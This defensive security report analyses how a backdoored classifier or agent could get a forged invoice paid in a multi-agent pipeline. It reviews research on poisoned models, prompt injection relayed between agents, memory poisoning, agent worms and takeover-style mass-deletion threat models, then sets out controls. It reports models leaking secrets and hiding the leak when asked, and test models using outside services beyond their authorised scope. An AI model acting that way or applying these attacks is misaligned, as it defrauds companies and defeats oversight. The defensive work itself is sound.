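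Boisvert and colleagues screened the poisoned examples from this experiment with four guard models, and none caught more than 8 percent of them. The guard with the best detection rate on customer-service data also flagged 52 percent of the harmless examples, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that such conversations normally contain. The backdoor still worked more than 90 percent of the time after the model was trained on thousands of clean examples.

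One of their tests measured whether an agent obeys text from a tool it has reason to trust. The tool appeared to log activity for compliance, but its reply contained an order to leak customer data. Before any poisoned training, an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model obeyed 17 percent of the time. After the researchers trained it on records of a teacher model that had followed such orders, it obeyed every time. The 17 percent figure best matches the supplier company's situation, where the planner would be a clean model reading text from a component that looks legitimate. However, that figure comes from a small, older model, and the study trained its agents only on examples, without the reinforcement learning that many developers add.

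*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, October 2026) shows that the trigger can be the agent's working environment. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to leak a secret once it had access to a command line and to behave normally in an ordinary chat. Tests that run the model without its tools would miss such a backdoor. In 20 trials, the prompt told the model not to run the kind of command it used for the leak, and it leaked the secret every time. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86 percent. In 10 further trials, the researchers asked the model what it had done, and it never disclosed the leak. The study covers one model at one size in one harness, with only six different opening messages.

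An outsider might not need access to an agent's training to plant a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data and then trained a command-line agent on clean examples. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, and it still sometimes worked on the largest when 1 in 200,000 pretraining items was poisoned. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compares attacks through an agent's memory, tools and environment in four kinds of agent, and finds that attacks through memory persist the most.

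None of these experiments tests whether a clean agent obeys the output of a separate, poisoned classifier. One search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no such experiment, but a single search could easily miss one.

Part of the evidence still applies to a small chat model used as a classifier. It is the same kind of model that these researchers poisoned, so an attacker could presumably train it to write a chosen sentence after a trigger. A BERT-style classifier can't write sentences, so an attacker could supply text only through its label names.

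A poisoned agent calls the harmful tool itself, while a poisoned classifier that outputs an instruction depends on another model to follow it. If the trigger produces the instruction 95 percent of the time and the planner follows it 17 percent of the time, the attack succeeds in about 16 percent of attempts (0.95 × 0.17). If the planner follows it only 2 percent of the time, the attack succeeds in about 2 percent. If the trigger instead produced the label "trusted" 95 percent of the time, a line of code that opens a gate for that label would open it every time the label appeared. An attacker who only wants one invoice paid would therefore do better with the label, but the instruction is useful for actions that no label can set off.

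### Whether current models would obey

Developers now train models to treat tool output as information, not as orders, and this training works against ordinary attacks. Ye and colleagues tested it by having an agent with command-line access summarise a web page that contained a fake user request to upload a secret file. In 100 attacks, most of the models obeyed 0 to 2 percent of the time, though gpt-oss-20b obeyed 26 percent of the time. Most of these rates are well below the 17 percent that Boisvert and colleagues measured and the 41 percent they found for a web-browsing agent, which suggests that a planner based on a stronger model would usually ignore an order in the classifier's output.

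The low rates depend on the wording of the attack. When Ye and colleagues added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56 and 70 percent for every model. In a related test on chatbots, they kept the argument but removed the imitated style, and success fell from 61 to 10 percent. They conclude that current models mostly recognise familiar attacks and don't reliably identify where a text comes from. They tested models released in 2025, so newer ones may resist better.

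The request in both studies was also conspicuous, because it told the agent to send private data to a stranger. A request to update a supplier's bank details looks like normal work for the supplier company's planner, so the planner may accept it more readily, though no experiment has tested this with a classifier.

Someone who hides an order in an invoice can reword it after each failure. The publisher of a poisoned classifier is at a disadvantage because the classifier's sentence was largely settled in training, so the publisher would have to guess how the company's planner works, what its tools do and what its prompt looks like. If the sentence fails once, it will probably fail again, and each attempt leaves a strange sentence in the company's logs.

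Telling the planner to ignore orders from the classifier would help only partly. Laddha and colleagues gave conflicting instructions explicit priorities and told models to follow the one with the higher priority. Reasoning helped the Qwen models obey this rule, but even with only two priority levels, every model obeyed it in less than 95 percent of its usable replies.

### Keeping free text away from the planner

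The company can prevent this attack by never passing the classifier's own text to the planner. The harness reads only the position of the highest score, a number from 0 to 3, and looks up the label in a list the company wrote, ignoring the label names in the downloaded package. If the classifier is a chat model, the harness accepts only an answer that exactly matches one of the four labels. If the answer is anything else, it sends the document to a person. The harness can save the model's written reason for staff to read, as long as no agent reads it.

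Jacob and colleagues apply the same idea to whole agents. In their design, a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but can't take actions, and a privileged agent chooses the actions but never sees that text. The quarantined agent may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and items from a list the designer has written and checked, none of which can express a new order.

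They built three examples to show that an agent can still do useful work this way:

- A shopping agent receives two numbers from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. It then uses the median of each.
- A scheduling agent receives a list of time slots and not the other person's emails.
- A programming agent receives the type of fault, the number of the file and the lines to examine, but not the text of the bug report.

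Jacob and colleagues tested these agents on 500 shopping requests, 100 meetings and 180 software faults, and reported that the success rate of prompt injection fell to zero. The guarantee comes from the design, not from how well the models resist attacks. Pant and colleagues likewise exclude from their theorem any system in which a separate mechanism that the model can't control decides whether to allow an action.

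Stricter designs keep even more from the agent that acts. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes one in which the privileged agent handles untrusted content only as a sealed value, which ordinary software opens at execution. In the supplier pipeline, an account number could then go from the invoice to the payment form without the planner reading it. In another design, an agent makes its whole plan from trusted information before anyone opens the document. The planner then can't adapt to the document's contents, which is a serious drawback for a company whose suppliers write about many different problems. A restricted summary allows some adaptation, but *Twin Agent* points out that the quarantined agent has to compress everything it saw, relevant or not.

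Restricting a classifier's output does not protect against a false label. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that mislead an agent with wrong values, and a "trusted" label on a forged invoice is such a value. A poisoned classifier limited to 2 bits of output can still open the payment gate.

The company would also have to restrict what its worker agents receive from the invoice, because they read that text too. The harness could give them only an amount, a supplier number from the company's own register and an account number that contains only digits. A forger could still enter false values in these fields but couldn't use them to pass a sentence to the agents.

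## Why chains of agents enlarge the damage

A false "trusted" label starts as one mistake about one document. The supplier company's planner then creates tasks based on it, four workers carry them out, and the executor sends the resulting emails and payments. How far the error spreads depends on how many agents use the result and whether any of them can check it.

### Four ways for a mistake to grow

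*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces cascades of false information to agents that treat a peer's output as a premise, to repetition, and to unchecked claims that agents store and use again. In the supplier pipeline, a false label can do more damage in four ways:

- Many agents reuse one result. When the planner decides to process the forged invoice, all four workers receive tasks based on that decision.
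- A later agent trusts a peer more than an outsider. The payment worker might question an odd request in a supplier's email but carry it out when the planner asks.
- An agent stores the result in shared memory. If a worker records the supplier as verified, other agents may rely on that note long after the invoice is closed.
- The result reaches an agent with wider permissions. The planner can't pay anyone, but the executor can.

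Storage is the slowest of these, but its effects can outlast the classifier, because replacing the classifier wouldn't delete the note. If the supplier sends one invoice a week and the note stays in memory for a year, the note could help up to 52 later invoices, none of which would need the trigger.

### Counting the bad steps

Suppose the false label leads to one planner decision, four worker tasks and 20 subtasks, five for each worker. That makes 25 bad steps in all. Now let c be the share of bad tasks that the receiving agent catches at each hand-over. The expected number of bad steps is

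1 + 4(1 − c) + 20(1 − c)².

| Share caught at each hand-over | Planner decisions | Worker tasks | Subtasks | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Catching half of the bad tasks removes two-thirds of the damage, but the number of bad steps still grows from one level to the next. With five subtasks per worker, that number shrinks only if the checks catch more than 80 percent of bad tasks.

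If every check relies on the classifier's label, none of them catches anything and the total stays at 25. Agents that run on the same model may have a milder form of this problem, tending to miss the same forgeries. Suppose each check catches half of the bad tasks. If the checks are independent, all 25 steps go ahead about once in 17 million attempts. If they always succeed or fail together, all 25 go ahead half the time, and the expected total rises from 8 to 13.

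The count treats every step as equally harmful, although a payment matters far more than a misfiled note. A chain of agents can help stop any single bad payment. A payment subtask has to get past two hand-overs, so it goes ahead 25 percent of the time if each hand-over catches half of the bad tasks, and 1 percent of the time if each catches 90 percent. Each added hand-over therefore gives the company another chance to stop a particular payment, but the mistake can do harm in more places when the chain is wider.

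### Requests from another agent

How much agents catch may depend on who is asking. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this with 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. They tried to make each model run malware on a test computer in three ways:

- The user gave the agent the malicious request directly. This worked on 17 of the 18 models, or 94.4 percent.
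- The researchers hid the request in a document that the agent looked up. This worked on 15 models, or 83.3 percent.
- One agent read the document but had no command-line access, so it passed the command to a second agent that did. This worked on all 18.

The three models that had resisted the document ran the malware when the request came from another agent. The setup also shows how a request can reach wider permissions, since the agent exposed to outside text couldn't run commands but could send requests to an agent that could.

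The researchers tried six wordings up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if at least one attempt worked, so the 100 percent figure doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded. The most effective wording had a success rate of 78 percent through documents and 100 percent through another agent.

Trust between agents may not fully explain the result either. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. The command also reached it without the manipulative text that surrounded it in the document, which may be what led a model to refuse the document. The experiment changed the sender, the agent's role and the wording together, so it can't separate their effects.

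By the time the payment worker receives its task, the planner has turned the forged invoice into a routine request with nothing suspicious left in it.

Lupinacci and colleagues also tested three of the models with a much narrower tool, for checking whether another computer responds. The direct and document attacks still worked on all three, because the models passed the attacker's command to the tool along with the address. The attack through another agent failed on all three, because the second agent took only the address from the request. When the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that can also start other programs, the attack through another agent worked on all three again. What an agent's tools could do therefore affected the outcome even when another agent made the request.

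The researchers gave these agents short prompts with little more than an instruction to work efficiently and securely. They did this to test what the models would refuse on their own. Newer models, or agents with stricter instructions, may refuse more often.

### A malicious message in a simulated laboratory

Stricter instructions can also make agents less useful. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, AAAI 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. The agents used five OpenAI models released in 2024, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

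Once the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious message meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They chose the recipient at random but excluded the manager, whose orders carry authority, and the robot engineer, who would probably have obeyed at once without telling anyone. The message would therefore usually have to spread to other agents. The researchers used 12 such messages and ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, 900 in all.

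Without any defence, 23.3 percent of the simulations ended in an explosion. The rate was 50 percent for GPT-4o mini, the weakest model. The agents mostly reworded the message when they passed it on, so a filter that looked for the original text would have missed many of the new versions.

The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added a safety warning to each agent's instructions. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a different malicious message safely. Each kind had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active one, in which it also warns the others. To check whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the researchers sent them odd but harmless requests and counted how many they carried out.

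| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning, refuse only | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning, refuse and alert others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory, refuse only | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory, refuse and alert others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings also made the agents carry out fewer harmless requests. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both warnings prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests carried out fell from 91.7 percent to 26.1 percent with the passive warning and 16.7 percent with the active one. If 500 of the supplier company's documents a day led to unusual but legitimate requests, the average drop from 87.1 to 52.3 percent would mean 174 more refusals a day.

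The false memories did not measurably reduce cooperation between agents, and the active version gave the best average protection. But results varied by model. GPT-3.5 Turbo avoided an explosion in 86.1 percent of simulations without a defence and in only 66.7 percent with the active warning, although chance could explain the difference, with 36 simulations in each condition. Peigné and colleagues also tested only simple attacks, and they measured cooperation by whether agents carried out odd requests, which is a rough measure.

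None of these defences is well suited to a false label, because they prepare an agent to recognise a malicious order, such as a demand to drop all safety rules. The supplier company's planner would instead send a worker a routine request to prepare a payment.

### Mistakes that return through memory

Even a single agent can spread a mistake, because its plans, stored notes and tool results go back into its prompt at the next step. *BackdoorAgent* tests seven published attacks, each of which tampers with only one of three stages: planning, memory or tools. The tests used agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive a simulated car. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and open models such as DeepSeek V3.2, are more recent than those in the laboratory simulations.

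Attacks on the GPT models succeeded on average 78 percent of the time through memory, 60 percent through tools and 44 percent through planning. The Claude model was more resistant, with rates of 55, 23 and 10 percent. Memory was the weakest stage for most model families, though attacks on the DeepSeek models worked slightly more often through tools. The paper's summary calls the GPT figures rates of "trigger persistence", but they are the same figures given elsewhere in the paper as average attack success, so they don't measure how many steps a trigger survived.

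The best evidence that errors compound comes from one attack on planning. On five open models, the attack succeeded 12 to 22 percent of the time when the agent answered questions or wrote code, but 92 to 98 percent of the time when the agent drove a car. *BackdoorAgent* attributes the difference to how each wrong driving decision changes the situation for the next one. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Reusing earlier results doesn't always help the attacker. On the website task, none of the six attacks tested on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9 percent of the time.

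Shared memory can carry the same problem from one agent to others. Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviews several experiments on poisoned memory. In one, AgentPoison, attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average, although the attacker poisoned less than 0.1 percent of the stored records. In another, researchers planted invented memories in AI assistants. When an assistant later retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of tests.

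In those experiments the attacker designed the harmful records, but in the supplier company an honest worker would write the false note that a supplier is verified. The note would look like every other note in the store, so a search for suspicious text would probably miss it. However, a record of why each supplier was marked as verified could help staff trace the error to the classifier's label.

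### When agents reinfect one another

If agents can pass a problem back to those that gave it to them, the damage may have no natural end. Matsuoka illustrates this with two groups of agents. Networked agents write messages and shared files, while more isolated agents use tools and read some of what the first group writes. A carrier is an agent that has taken on a harmful rule and can pass it on. The calculation starts from the number of new carriers that one carrier creates, on average, before someone removes it:

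| | New networked carriers | New isolated carriers |
|---|---|---|
| From one networked carrier | a = 0.75 | b = 0.40 |
| From one isolated carrier | c = 0.55 | d = 0.45 |

Matsuoka invented these values for the illustration. Within each group, the problem would die out, because each networked carrier creates only 0.75 new networked carriers and each isolated carrier creates only 0.45 new isolated ones. If the groups had no contact, 100 networked carriers would be followed by 75, 56 and 42 in the next three generations.

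With contact, those 100 carriers create 75 networked and 40 isolated ones, or 115 in all. The isolated carriers then infect networked agents in turn, and the next two generations have about 126 and 138. The long-run growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table, read as a matrix:

½ [ a + d + √( (a − d)² + 4bc ) ] = ½ (1.20 + √0.97) ≈ 1.092.

Each generation is about 9 percent larger than the last, so the number of carriers doubles roughly every eight generations. When a and d are both below one, contact between the groups causes growth exactly when

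bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

Here the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375. Matsuoka then lowers all four values, as a company might by isolating messages and removing carriers faster. The growth factor falls to 0.381, and 100 carriers become 43, then 17, then 6. A company that tested each group separately would have judged the original system safe, because the danger came from the loop between the groups.

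The calculation holds only while carriers are few, conditions stay the same and each carrier acts independently. It can't predict the final damage, because real agents often share models and passwords, and defenders respond.

The supplier pipeline, as described so far, doesn't fit this model because its documents move only from the intake agent to the executor, and no worker sends anything back to the planner. The loop's growth factor is therefore zero, but the false label can still cause 25 bad steps. Since a growth factor below one doesn't prove that a one-way pipeline is safe, the company needs to count the steps that depend on the label.

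Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a similar test for a false claim that spreads among agents. In its early stages, the claim grows if

βρ > δ,

where β is the chance that one agent's message makes another adopt the claim in a given round, δ is the rate at which agents give it up again, and ρ measures how much the links between agents feed back on one another. If all links run one way, ρ is zero. The test then predicts no growth, although the claim can still pass from the first agent to the last.

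Experiments with self-copying messages fit the loop model better. Matsuoka describes Morris-II, an attack on email assistants that store incoming messages and reuse them when writing new ones. In one setup, about one generated message in five infected another assistant. At that rate, the attack would grow only if an infected assistant sent more than five messages, on average, before someone removed it.

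AgentWorm, another attack in the same review, used the agent framework OpenClaw. A single message made an agent save harmful instructions in its startup file and pass them to other agents. Across 2,250 trials with five models, the whole sequence worked 63 percent of the time. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 tests. When an agent's permissions blocked the attack but not its spread, that agent might still pass the instructions to another with more authority.

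A written order from a poisoned classifier could spread between agents that share a memory or write to one another, if the order includes an instruction to copy it. A bare "trusted" label contains no such instruction, so it can't spread this way.

The trigger phrase might also come back if the company's reply quotes the forged invoice, because the recipient's answer may quote that reply. The classifier would then label the answer "trusted" too. If each triggering document leads to another 0.8 on average, the chain will average 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five documents, including the first, before it dies out. With an average above one, the chain would tend to keep growing until someone broke the loop. This is an inference from how email works, and none of these experiments tested it.

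### Whether later agents correct the mistake

A later agent can also notice that something is wrong. In the laboratory simulations, about three-quarters of the undefended runs ended without an explosion. In one run where every agent had the active false memory, the first agent still fell for the malicious message, but the message it sent made the others suspicious, and they warned one another.

Retelling can also weaken an attack. In tests that stopped at five agents, AgentWorm's instructions travelled through more than four on average when a link or software add-on carried them. They travelled through only about three when agents passed them on in ordinary language, because the wording degraded.

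Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that chains can also reduce ordinary errors. They ran 500 chains in which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B answered questions from ten fields. Each agent answered after seeing the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support from reference facts. In chains of three agents, the average score fell by about a third, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

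Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have lost some correct information while removing unsupported claims. The scores relied partly on a language model as judge, which may overlook the same errors as the models it judges. Even so, the experiment counts against the idea that every hand-over makes a mistake worse.

Xie and colleagues found the opposite when they planted one false claim and tracked which agents came to state it or rely on it. They left out agents that mentioned the claim only to reject it. The result depended somewhat on how the agents were connected:

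| Arrangement | Chance that one message spreads the claim in a round (β) | Share of agents that finally adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Star: one central agent connects the others | 67% | 100% |
| Chain: each agent passes its result to the next | 92% | 92% |
| Layers with links between neighbours | 85% | 82% |
| Mesh: agents exchange messages without a central agent | 37% | 98% |

The claim spread least in the layered arrangement with links between neighbours, but even there it reached 82 percent of the agents. In the mesh, a single message was much less persuasive than in the other arrangements, yet almost every agent adopted the claim because each heard it from several others. If five peers each have an independent 37 percent chance of persuading an agent, at least one succeeds 90 percent of the time. Agents that adopted the claim rarely gave it up, at an estimated rate of at most 2.5 percent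 a round. The supplier pipeline most resembles the star, with the planner at its centre.

The two results are compatible. Xie and colleagues note that groups of agents filter out independent errors but tend to amplify a claim that they keep reusing as context. Software that the researchers added to check messages between agents kept the claim from taking hold in at least 89 percent of runs. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, each agent could compare the earlier answers with its own knowledge of the subject.

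A language model cannot determine on its own whether a bank account belongs to a particular supplier. The payment worker can catch the forgery only if it can check the invoice against other information, such as the account on file or the original order. If it receives only an amount and the label "trusted", even a much better model would have no grounds for refusing the payment.

Giving worker agents only a few fixed fields is a defence against hidden instructions, but it can make a false label harder to catch, because the agents never see an odd sentence or a changed letterhead. They could still compare the account number with the one on file, unless an earlier false label has already caused that record to be changed.

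## Which controls break the sequence, and whether it has ever been seen whole

The supplier company can't prove that its classifier is clean or count on later agents to notice a false label. But a forged invoice leads to a payment only if every necessary step succeeds, so the company can still keep its money by concentrating on the steps it can block reliably.

### Necessary conditions and cut sets

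Satoshi Matsuoka works out this idea for a much larger disaster in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. In his scenario, many agents carry the same hidden rule, and a common signal makes them delete every file and backup they can reach. He calls it "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own commanders. Six conditions have to hold together:

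- Implant (I): a harmful rule exists in a model, an agent's memory or the harness.
- Dormancy (D): the rule survives, unnoticed, until the attacker needs it.
- Trigger (T): something the agent reads activates the rule.
- Authority (A): the harness lets the agent carry out the harmful action.
- Reachable target (W): something valuable lies within reach of that action.
- Failed recovery (U): detection, containment and recovery don't keep the damage small.

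The core of the disaster is I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U, where ∧ means "and". Damage on this scale also requires the rule to reach many agents, which can happen in three ways. A popular model can carry the rule to its users before someone broadcasts the trigger. Attackers can plant the rule after release, for example in shared memory, and then broadcast the trigger. Infected agents can also pass the rule to one another.

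A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route to the outcome, and it is minimal if every member is needed. Each of the six core conditions is a minimal cut set by itself, because every route needs all six. Blocking only one way of reaching agents is not enough. If a defender stops trigger broadcasts, infected agents can still pass the rule on, so the defender has to stop both. Alternatively, the defender can block all three of poisoned releases, later planting and spread between agents.

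Removing a condition prevents only the outcome under analysis. Good recovery, for example, doesn't undo the first deletion, but it keeps that deletion from becoming a lasting loss across many organisations.

Defenders can also remove some of these conditions more reliably than others. Ruling out an implant or a trigger requires judging what a model's weights or a text might mean, which is never certain, but ordinary software can use fixed rules to limit authority, targets and the loss of backups. Matsuoka ran no new experiments, and the underlying mathematics is standard. His conclusions hold only if the outside controls work as described and cannot be bypassed.

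### The same test for the forged invoice

Matsuoka doesn't analyse classifiers that label invoices, so the following application of his method is not his. With ∨ for "or", the premises of the supplier example combine like this:

paid forgery = hidden trigger ∧ adoption ∧ delivery ∧ no outside barrier ∧ (code acts on the label ∨ (an agent acts on the output ∧ later agents accept the result))

The company can prevent the payment by removing any one of the four conditions before the bracket. The bracket contains two routes to payment, so the company would have to block both. If a line of code pays every "trusted" invoice, making the worker agents more suspicious won't prevent the payment. The company would have to change that code and also either make the later agents check the classifier's result or keep it away from them.

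| Premise | Control that could remove it | How firmly it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier hides a trigger | Tests and scanners | Weakly, because no test certifies every model as clean |
| The company adopts it | Pinning, signatures and provenance records | Firmly for the identity of the file, weakly for its behaviour |
| The trigger reaches it | Accepting documents only from registered suppliers | Partly, because a forger can register or break into a supplier's account |
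| Something acts on its output | A fixed list of labels, none of which lifts a check | Firmly, but the classifier then saves less time |
| Later agents accept the result | Independent checks that fail closed | Partly, because models often share mistakes |
| Nothing outside the models stops the payment | Payment limits, account comparison and a human signature | Firmly for limits and comparisons that cover every payment, less so for people |

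Scanners are a poor basis for approving a model even when they find most backdoors. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner classed four of five backdoored files as backdoored, but it classed the fifth and all 17 clean files as suspicious. No file got a clean result, so a company that required one could not have installed any of them.

Unlike controls on the trigger, an outside barrier also stops a forged invoice that the classifier mislabels by ordinary error, or one that tricks the planner with a hidden instruction. Matsuoka explains that such barriers are easier to get right because software can use a fixed test to decide whether a particular payment is allowed, while whether a model contains a hidden rule is an open-ended question.

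### Why evidence for each step is not evidence for the whole

Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks in four levels: A for controlled experiments, B for weaknesses seen in real products or released models, C for confirmed incidents and malicious files in circulation, and D for hypotheses. Each grade applies to one step of an attack. Evidence for every step shows that each step is feasible, but not that anyone has carried out the whole attack. Even if every step had reached level C in a different incident, the whole attack would reach it only when one real incident included all of them.

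For the same reason, multiplying success rates from separate experiments does not give a forecast. The experiments used different models, tasks and attackers, and a step may become easier or harder when combined with the others. The earlier figure of 16 percent, for an order that a poisoned classifier passes to a clean planner, is therefore only an illustration.

Multiplying the rates can mislead even when they all come from one system, because it assumes that the premises are independent. If each of the six premises holds in 90 percent of cases at the same company, the product is 53 percent. The true share of cases in which all six hold could be as low as 40 percent, if no two premises fail in the same case, or as high as 90 percent, if they always fail together. If each premise holds in 50 percent of cases, the range is zero to 50 percent.

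### Whether anyone has seen the whole sequence

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case of the complete Order 66 sequence. He also found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model, the first step in the supplier example. These findings do not cover private incidents. A good backdoor leaves few traces, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for a conspicuous attack.

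Real incidents have come close to parts of the sequence, though neither of the two cases described here involved a learned trigger. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to put an instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant. The instruction directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, and only the attacker's syntax error kept the malicious code from running. In another study that Matsuoka reviews, researchers examined 98,380 public add-ons for agents and confirmed 157 as malicious.

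Reports since August have added evidence for single steps of the sequence. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a method called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by changing fewer than 10 rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. In one example, a change in the date made the agent download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method, so on Matsuoka's scale this is level A evidence.

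The three models that Düzgün found in November, whose chat templates contained instructions for coding agents, are closer to a real case. They would reach level C because they were malicious files on a public hub, but their triggers were not learned. ThreatRoundup notes that the attack worked only if the user had let an agent run commands, and no report describes an agent running the script. A search of reports up to early December 2026 found no complete case either, though it was narrower than Matsuoka's review.

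### Authority outside the models

Even without a complete case, the company has reason to place its strongest controls outside the models. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body of large AI developers, recommends limits on tools and permitted actions that no text in an agent's prompt can override. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone, because research on prompt injection is still immature. Matsuoka similarly recommends treating every tool call as an untrusted proposal and having separate software check its operation, destination, amount and rate against fixed rules.

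A limit that is only stated is much weaker than one the system enforces. Matsuoka describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access but authorised them to target only a simulated network. In two events, a model used real outside accounts or services anyway. By contrast, in the July break-in at Hugging Face, the intruding agent obtained write access to some source code and tried to use the automated build system to search for more credentials, but execution policies blocked the dangerous part of that attempt.

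A poisoned classifier can affect a payment rule even when the rule is written in ordinary code. The rule that raises the payment limit from $5,000 to $50,000 for "trusted" invoices depends on the classifier's label, so a poisoned classifier can change the limit. The company has to base its payment rules on facts that neither the classifier nor an agent can change.

The agents must not be able to edit the rule either. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 packages on npm, a public index of program code. It wrote startup commands into the settings of coding agents, so its code ran again whenever a session began. A payment limit stored in such a settings file would offer little protection.

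Every payment also has to go through the rule. If the executor can reach the bank's website through a browser tool, it can bypass a limit in the payment tool. The limit also has to cover totals, since ten invoices of $4,900 each add up to $49,000 though none reaches $5,000.

In *The Agentic Kill Chain* (2026), Piccardo, Italiano and Martino analyse an invented fraud against a group of agents. They point out that a common protocol for messages between agents checks who sent a request, but not whether the request makes sense for that sender. One defence they propose is a circuit breaker, a mechanical stop that contains damage regardless of what the agents have concluded. The supplier company could use one to freeze payments whenever those to recently changed accounts exceed $20,000 in a day.

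The company can still use its classifier if labels may only add checks and never remove them. A "suspicious" document would still go to the security staff, while a "trusted" one would get the normal treatment. A document falsely labelled "trusted" could still miss the extra attention it deserved, but the label could no longer switch off the scanner or raise a limit. The Forum also favours combining fixed rules with classifiers, because fixed rules alone may make a system too restrictive.

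### Permissions, isolation and logs

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do after it accepts a false result. The Forum describes a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The company's executor may have all three, since it can send mail, receives text derived from invoices and may need contracts to answer questions. The company could divide the executor's work between an agent that makes payments and another that writes only to registered addresses. This would make it harder to leak a contract, but fraud with a forged invoice doesn't require private data, so the payment rules would still have to stop it.

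Isolation, often called sandboxing, means running a program where it can't reach other files, networks or credentials. The classifier needs none of these, because it only receives text and returns a label. Isolating it would contain malicious code in the downloaded package, but a false label would still reach the harness, because the sandbox has to let labels through.

Isolation can be very effective for agents with tools. In the AgentWorm experiments that Matsuoka reviews, running agents in temporary sandboxes reduced complete infection chains to zero, while the most specific written warning only lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. Matsuoka also notes that an isolated agent could destroy only the contents of a disposable workspace, whereas all three ways of spreading a hidden rule remain open in a network of agents that share memory, messages and credentials.

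Logs that agents can't alter can help staff work out what happened, but they don't prevent a payment. The company would need to record the classifier's version, each label, each proposed action and each decision by the payment rules. If it later discovers the trigger, staff can list every document that received a false "trusted" label. A log of actions can also expose a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a study of agents that behaved correctly until the system date reached a chosen year and then added a call that leaked credentials. The agents' visible replies never mentioned the call, but monitoring tool calls could catch it.

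Monitoring a model's internal activity may help too. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which describes the Lazarus method, reports that simple detectors trained on this activity in three models distinguished texts with and without a trigger more than 96 percent of the time. But half of the test texts contained a trigger, and the researchers had examples of it for training, which the supplier company lacks. At 10,000 documents a day, even a 4 percent false alarm rate would produce 400 false alarms daily.

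### What recovery can restore

Backups help more with deleted files than with payments. The company can restore a supplier record from a stored copy, but it may never recover money that has left the bank. It could hold the first payment to any new account for two days, so that it can cancel the payment if it finds a mistake in that time.

Recovery can start before anyone understands the trigger. Matsuoka recommends first revoking the agents' credentials, cutting their outside connections and making shared storage read-only. Staff then rebuild everything that might still carry the fault. For the supplier company, that includes the classifier, the notes marking a supplier as "verified" and any bank details that agents changed. Restoring a backup made after a false change would bring back the false account number, so staff need records of where each entry came from. Matsuoka also recommends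 keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration.

People who have already downloaded a poisoned model still have the file after a hub withdraws it, as KIberblick pointed out after Hugging Face disabled the five malicious repositories in November. Düzgün's scanning tool can build a clean copy of such a file by repairing its template and removing hidden programs, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a learned trigger would survive.

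### The forged invoice in two designs

Suppose the forger sends a $40,000 invoice with the trigger phrase and a new bank account. The poisoned classifier returns "trusted" in both designs below.

| Part of the pipeline | Weak design | Hardened design |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | A label and a written reason, both of which the planner reads | A number from 0 to 3, which the harness turns into a label |
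| Effect of "trusted" | Skips the scanner and the reviewer | Removes no check |
| Bank accounts on file | Worker agents can change them | A person changes them after phoning the supplier on a number already on file |
| Payments | "Trusted" raises the limit to $50,000 | A separate payment service requires a matching account and order, and a signature above $5,000 a day for each supplier |
| Logs and backups | Agents can alter them | Separate staff and credentials protect them |

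In the weak design, the executor pays the $40,000. Each further invoice with the trigger can take up to $50,000. If the written reason also leads to a change in the supplier's account on file, later forgeries need no trigger and can take up to $5,000 each without a second approval. Replacing the classifier stops the false labels but does not restore the supplier's original account.

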